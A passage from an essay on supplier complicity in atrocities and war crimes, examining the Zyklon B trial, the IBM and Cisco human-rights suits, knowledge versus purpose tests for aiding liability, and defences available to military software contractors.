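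A product's export classification is useful evidence about its design, but it does not determine moral blame. An ally may defend itself lawfully with a rifle on the munitions list, and a murderer may use a chemical that is on no list. Governments draw up the lists mainly to keep military capabilities away from rivals and dangerous users, and a licence shows only that the government permitted the sale.

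Export law considers a product's use as well as its design, so a seller of general-purpose products may have to consider what buyers will do with them. The Kenyan bill provides for "end-use control", which lets officials restrict an unlisted item over concerns about a weapons programme or a military use. An ordinary computer could need a licence if the exporter knew that a missile factory had ordered it.

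### The men who sold Zyklon B

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from the pest-control firm Tesch & Stabenow: its owner, Bruno Tesch; his deputy, Karl Weinbacher; and the senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. *The Zyklon B Case*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of the trial, records that the prosecution accused them of supplying poison gas to the SS, knowing that the SS used it to murder people in concentration camps.

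Zyklon B, which was almost entirely prussic acid, was a real pesticide used to kill lice in barracks and ships. The firm provided equipment, technicians and training as well as gas. It was the exclusive agent east of the Elbe, although the manufacturer sent the gas directly to customers. According to the prosecution, Auschwitz was receiving nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

The prosecution relied on evidence about Tesch's advice to show adaptation, and didn't need to show that anyone had altered the gas. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that he had seen Tesch's report of a meeting with military officers. The officers had complained that burying growing numbers of Jews after shooting them was unhygienic, and proposed using prussic acid. In Sehm's account, Tesch recommended releasing the gas in a closed space, as for vermin, and promised to train SS men. Sehm had copied the contents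 into a note, which he burnt the next day. A stenographer testified that Tesch had told her about the killing and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied both accounts.

His lawyer also made a legal argument close to the modern toolmaker's defence. He said that supplying a material with "quite legitimate purposes" was no war crime, and that the charge could succeed only if the material was necessarily meant for killing people. Weinbacher's lawyer added that killing people took so much less gas than killing insects that nobody would have noticed the difference in the orders. If that was true, the size of the deliveries to Auschwitz was weak evidence that the defendants knew about the killing.

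The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members that they had to be sure of three facts: that Allied nationals had died from Zyklon B, that this firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher. Tesch's lawyer then asked for leniency, arguing that the SS would have achieved its aims by other means if Tesch had refused, but the court sentenced both men to death, and the British authorities hanged them.

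Drosihn's acquittal had a different basis. The judge advocate asked whether a man in his subordinate position could have influenced or prevented the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, knowing how it was used would not make him guilty. This resembles the Control Principle from the philosophical debate, but it protected Drosihn only from the charge of supplying gas. Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Tesch & Stabenow Case* (2017), an exhibition text in German, states that Drosihn had himself taught courses for the SS, which he had denied at the trial. After his acquittal he returned to the firm as a partner. A charge based on technical help might have been harder to answer, although lessons in delousing clothes would not amount to instruction in murder.

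The engineer who lowers the matching threshold for a targeting staff has a weaker defense than Drosihn had. She may have no say over her company's contract, but she controls the setting that affects which trucks the staff see.

The court did not give detailed reasons for its verdict, so using it as a precedent requires some caution. The War Crimes Commission took the verdict to mean that the laws of war apply to "anybody who is in a position to assist in their violation". The detailed rules on attacks apply to states, armed groups and their forces, but a civilian who sells to them can still become an accomplice when they break those rules.

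### Knowledge and purpose

To convict someone of aiding a crime, a court needs proof of both an act and a state of mind. For the act, international tribunals have generally required assistance that had a substantial effect on the crime. Some American courts, and perhaps the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, require a different state of mind than these tribunals do.

Suppose a man tells a shopkeeper that he is going to burn down his neighbour's house and needs petrol. The shopkeeper hopes the house survives but wants the money, so he sells the petrol. The shopkeeper is an accomplice under a knowledge test, because he knew he was helping, but not under a strict purpose test, because he did not sell the petrol in order to have the house burnt down.

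Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, covers anyone who assists "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime". The statute doesn't define "purpose", and scholars disagree about whether it has the broader meaning that Article 30 gives to intent. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If "purpose" includes that awareness, a supplier could be guilty without wanting the crime to happen. Article 25(3)(d) separately covers some people who knowingly contribute to a crime by a group, even if they don't aim to facilitate it.

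The fullest defence of the knowledge test in these cases is *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The judges traced the test from the trials after the Second World War to the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone. They regarded the Rome Statute's wording as a compromise between governments and noted that, under Article 10, the treaty's definitions do not limit other international law. They also contrasted Tesch with the managers in *Krauch*, whom a Nuremberg tribunal acquitted over poison gas sales because the evidence did not show that they knew of the gas's criminal use.

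The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had relied on the post-war acquittal of a German banker, Karl Rasche, as evidence that aiding a crime requires purpose. The Ninth Circuit replied that the tribunal acquitted him because his acts did not amount to aiding, whatever he intended. The Ninth Circuit has the better argument on the history. A purpose test protects ordinary traders from prosecution for what they only half suspected, but a court can also protect them by requiring strong proof of knowledge.

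Weinbacher's guilt may depend on whether the test is knowledge or purpose. No witness said he wanted anyone dead, and the prosecution pointed to his position and his access to the firm's books. He also earned a commission on profits. If he knew what the SS did with the gas and sold it for the money, he meets the knowledge test but perhaps not a strict purpose test. Purpose is easier to prove against Tesch because of Sehm's story about the offer of training.

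### IBM and identity documents in South Africa

American courts applied both tests to IBM. Victims of South African apartheid sued the company under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring civil claims in federal courts for certain violations of international law. They alleged that IBM had provided computers, software and training that officials used to strip Black South Africans of their nationality and assign them to separate territories.

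In 2009 a federal trial judge in New York allowed claims against IBM to proceed. JD Supra's *Alien Tort Statute Case Update*, a lawyers' summary, explains that the judge required knowledge, not intent. The judge thought that just doing business in a pariah state, or supplying interchangeable goods, was unlikely to create liability. But the plaintiffs alleged more than this. According to the Ninth Circuit's later account, they claimed IBM had developed software "specifically designed to produce identity documents" and remove people's nationality.

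Six years later, the Second Circuit considered each of the plaintiffs' allegations separately and ruled against them in *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co* (2015). IBM's South African subsidiary had trained officials, but the judges held that the statute did not cover conduct abroad. IBM had bid for a contract to make passbooks, but another company won it, so IBM's bid had not helped anyone commit a crime. The most serious allegation was that IBM had developed, in the United States, a machine and a program to create identity documents for Bophuthatswana, one of the separate territories.

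The judges accepted that these documents were an essential component of racial separation and that IBM had done the work in the United States. The claim failed because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that IBM acted with the purpose of facilitating apartheid. At most, the judges wrote, IBM had known that its acts might do so. They described the system as hardware and software "to collect innocuous population data".

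That description seems too generous. A name and an address are innocuous in a library's records, but not in a system that decides whether a person may remain a citizen. A defender of the spreadsheet comparison would describe a target list the same way, as rows of data with no moral character of their own. The court makes a better, narrower point that a complaint must contain facts from which a judge can infer the company's purpose, and can't just assert it. No court tried the allegations, so the case doesn't establish what IBM knew or wanted.

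Much the same allegations had therefore survived in 2009 and failed in 2015. The complaint and the law on conduct abroad had both changed in between, but the state-of-mind test decided the outcome on the identity system.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999, sued Cisco in 2011. Cisco makes general-purpose equipment that directs traffic on computer networks. The plaintiffs alleged that it had done more than sell equipment for the Golden Shield, China's internet surveillance system. They said that its engineers in California had designed a system containing a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity that identified Falun Gong users. They also alleged that the company had connected databases across China, included new signatures in regular upgrades and trained security officers.

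Chinese officers allegedly used Cisco's technology to find, detain and torture Falun Gong believers. As evidence of what Cisco knew, the plaintiffs cited a company presentation that included *douzheng*, a term for violent political campaigns, among the project's main purposes. Shareholders had repeatedly raised human rights concerns in resolutions. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) cites presentations reviewed by the Associated Press, including one from 2008 advertising that Cisco's products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. Cisco has denied customising its products for repression, and no court has tried the facts.

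The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim against Cisco to proceed in 2023. The judges applied the knowledge test, but added that the same allegations would probably satisfy the purpose test too. If Cisco had tailored its product to the persecution to win the contract, it had supported the persecution and profited from it. The choice of test matters less when a company adapts its product to the crime itself, because such adaptation is rarely accidental.

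Cisco also argued that its tools had lawful uses. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument, as the Hamburg court had rejected Tesch's version of it. It quoted the Sierra Leone tribunal's judgment against Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president, that "perfectly innocuous items, such as satellite phones" could help people commit crimes. In another precedent, a Nuremberg tribunal convicted Waldemar Klingelhoefer partly because he had located Communist officials and handed lists of them to his superiors, whose units then killed them. Under that precedent, compiling a list of names can be a substantial contribution to murder if the compiler knows what the list is for.

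Cisco (2025) then put three questions to the Supreme Court. The first and third asked whether two American statutes allowed victims to sue accomplices at all. The second asked whether plaintiffs had to show purpose or whether knowledge was enough. In January 2026 the justices agreed to hear only the first and third (Supreme Court, *No. 24-856*).

On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al*, holding that judges may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, reasoned that creating such rights belongs to Congress and that these suits interfere with foreign policy. Since there was no right to sue over the violation itself, there could be none over aiding it. The court left open claims for three offences that the lawmakers of 1789 would have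 known: piracy, violations of safe conduct and offences against ambassadors. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 doesn't cover people who only aid torture.

The ruling neither clears Cisco of the allegations nor settles whether liability requires purpose or only knowledge. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in dissent that Cisco had not disputed, before the Supreme Court, that international law recognises liability for aiding these abuses. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, criticised the decision in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling* (2026). Its headline suggests that American technology companies may now help foreign governments with repression. That is a little strong, because Congress could still create a right to sue and prosecutors may be able to use other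 laws. But most foreign victims have lost what was probably their best route to an American court.

### When the customer's strike is lawful

A vendor cannot be an accomplice to a lawful act. If the flatbed truck carries a rocket launcher and the strike complies with the law of war, the vendor is not an accomplice, even if it knew about the attack and wanted it to succeed. Alex Karp's wish to help kill America's enemies is therefore not, by itself, a criminal purpose. In IBM's case, the Second Circuit treated the underlying violation as a separate requirement and did not need to decide whether the plaintiffs had met it.

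An unlawful strike isn't always a crime. If the staff fail to make a feasible check and hit a load of drainpipes, their state may have broken the law of war. The Rome Statute's offence of attacking civilians requires an intentional attack on them, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. The difference matters in the Minab case because the UN mission accused those responsible of recklessness. A supplier could be an accomplice to a war crime only if a criminal court decided that the strike was one. Prosecutors would still have to prove what that supplier knew, and no public evidence shows that anyone at Palantir knew about the school.

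In the table's hypothetical cases, some crews deliberately attack civilian trucks and nobody has stopped them. The platform substantially helps these crews in every row except the last. "Strict purpose" means the supplier must want to help with the crime.

| What the vendor knows and wants | Knowledge test | Strict purpose | Purpose read with Article 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the army carries out strikes | Not met | Not met | Not met |
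| Knows that these attacks will continue, dislikes them and wants the fee | Met | Not met | Probably met |
| Adds a tool for finding civilian trucks at the crews' request, to win a renewal | Met | Probably met | Met |
| Wants the attacks to succeed, but its software never works | Met, but no substantial help | Met, but no substantial help | Met, but no substantial help |

For a software company, the choice of test matters most in the second row. In the last row, the vendor would not be liable for aiding a completed crime, but it would still be blameworthy under Lepora and Goodin's formula because it shared the purpose.

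Most armies fall between the first two rows. Suppose, for illustration, that one strike in 500 is a war crime. A company whose platform helped with 13,000 strikes could expect to have assisted 26 crimes without knowing of any of them in advance. The knowledge test doesn't require a supplier to know the precise crime, and the Ninth Circuit cites cases in which awareness of a "substantial likelihood" was enough. If courts treated every such statistical expectation as knowledge, almost anyone who sold important equipment to an army in a long war would be a criminal.

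In 2013 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general who had sent supplies to the Bosnian Serb army, because he had not specifically directed the help towards that army's crimes. A differently composed bench rejected this requirement less than a year later. The later view fits the earlier cases better, but the first bench faced a real difficulty because the Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing crimes. Sensible evidence of a supplier's knowledge would include reports of repeated unlawful strikes by the same unit, or requests for a feature that has no lawful use.

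If the allegations against Cisco are true, persecution was a central purpose of the system it adapted, so the company could expect ordinary use to cause harm. Most targeting work is different, because a targeting platform can be used every day for lawful strikes. Its maker therefore has a much better defence than Cisco, until it learns that a customer regularly uses the platform for something else.

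### Defences for American military contractors

The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies, and the United States is not a member. Victims who want compensation from an American supplier would more often sue in American civil courts, where military contractors have additional defences.

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. A Marine pilot had drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a manufacturer can avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

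The first condition could be hard to meet for a targeting platform. If the Pentagon specified how the screen should show a doubtful match, the company could point to that decision, but the defence is weaker if the company's designers chose the display and officials merely accepted the product. The third condition gives vendors a reason to report problems, because a company that knew officers were trusting the software to catch outdated records and said nothing would risk losing the defence.

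Another defence comes from a law that keeps the US government immune from claims over its forces' combat activities in wartime. Some courts have extended this protection to contractors. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims against both. It reasoned that the law imposes no duty of reasonable care towards people whom American forces attack in combat, even by mistake. A family suing a software vendor over a mistaken strike would face a similar argument. Courts have disagreed about how far the protection extends, especially when a contractor has disobeyed military instructions.

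Contractors can also cite the *Cisco* ruling. CACI, which supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, was appealing against a 2024 jury award of $42 million to three former detainees. In July 2026 it argued that *Cisco* bars courts from recognising the detainees' claims, because torture is not among the three offences that the Supreme Court left open (CACI, 2026). If the argument succeeds, it will protect a contractor whose employees worked inside the prison, far closer to the harm than most software vendors are.

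These defences mainly concern who can recover money from whom, and they exist partly to stop civil courts from second-guessing military decisions. A successful defence doesn't show that the supplier acted well, because a company could win under *Koohi* without anyone examining what its engineers knew, how they designed the screen or whether they had warned the officers who used it.
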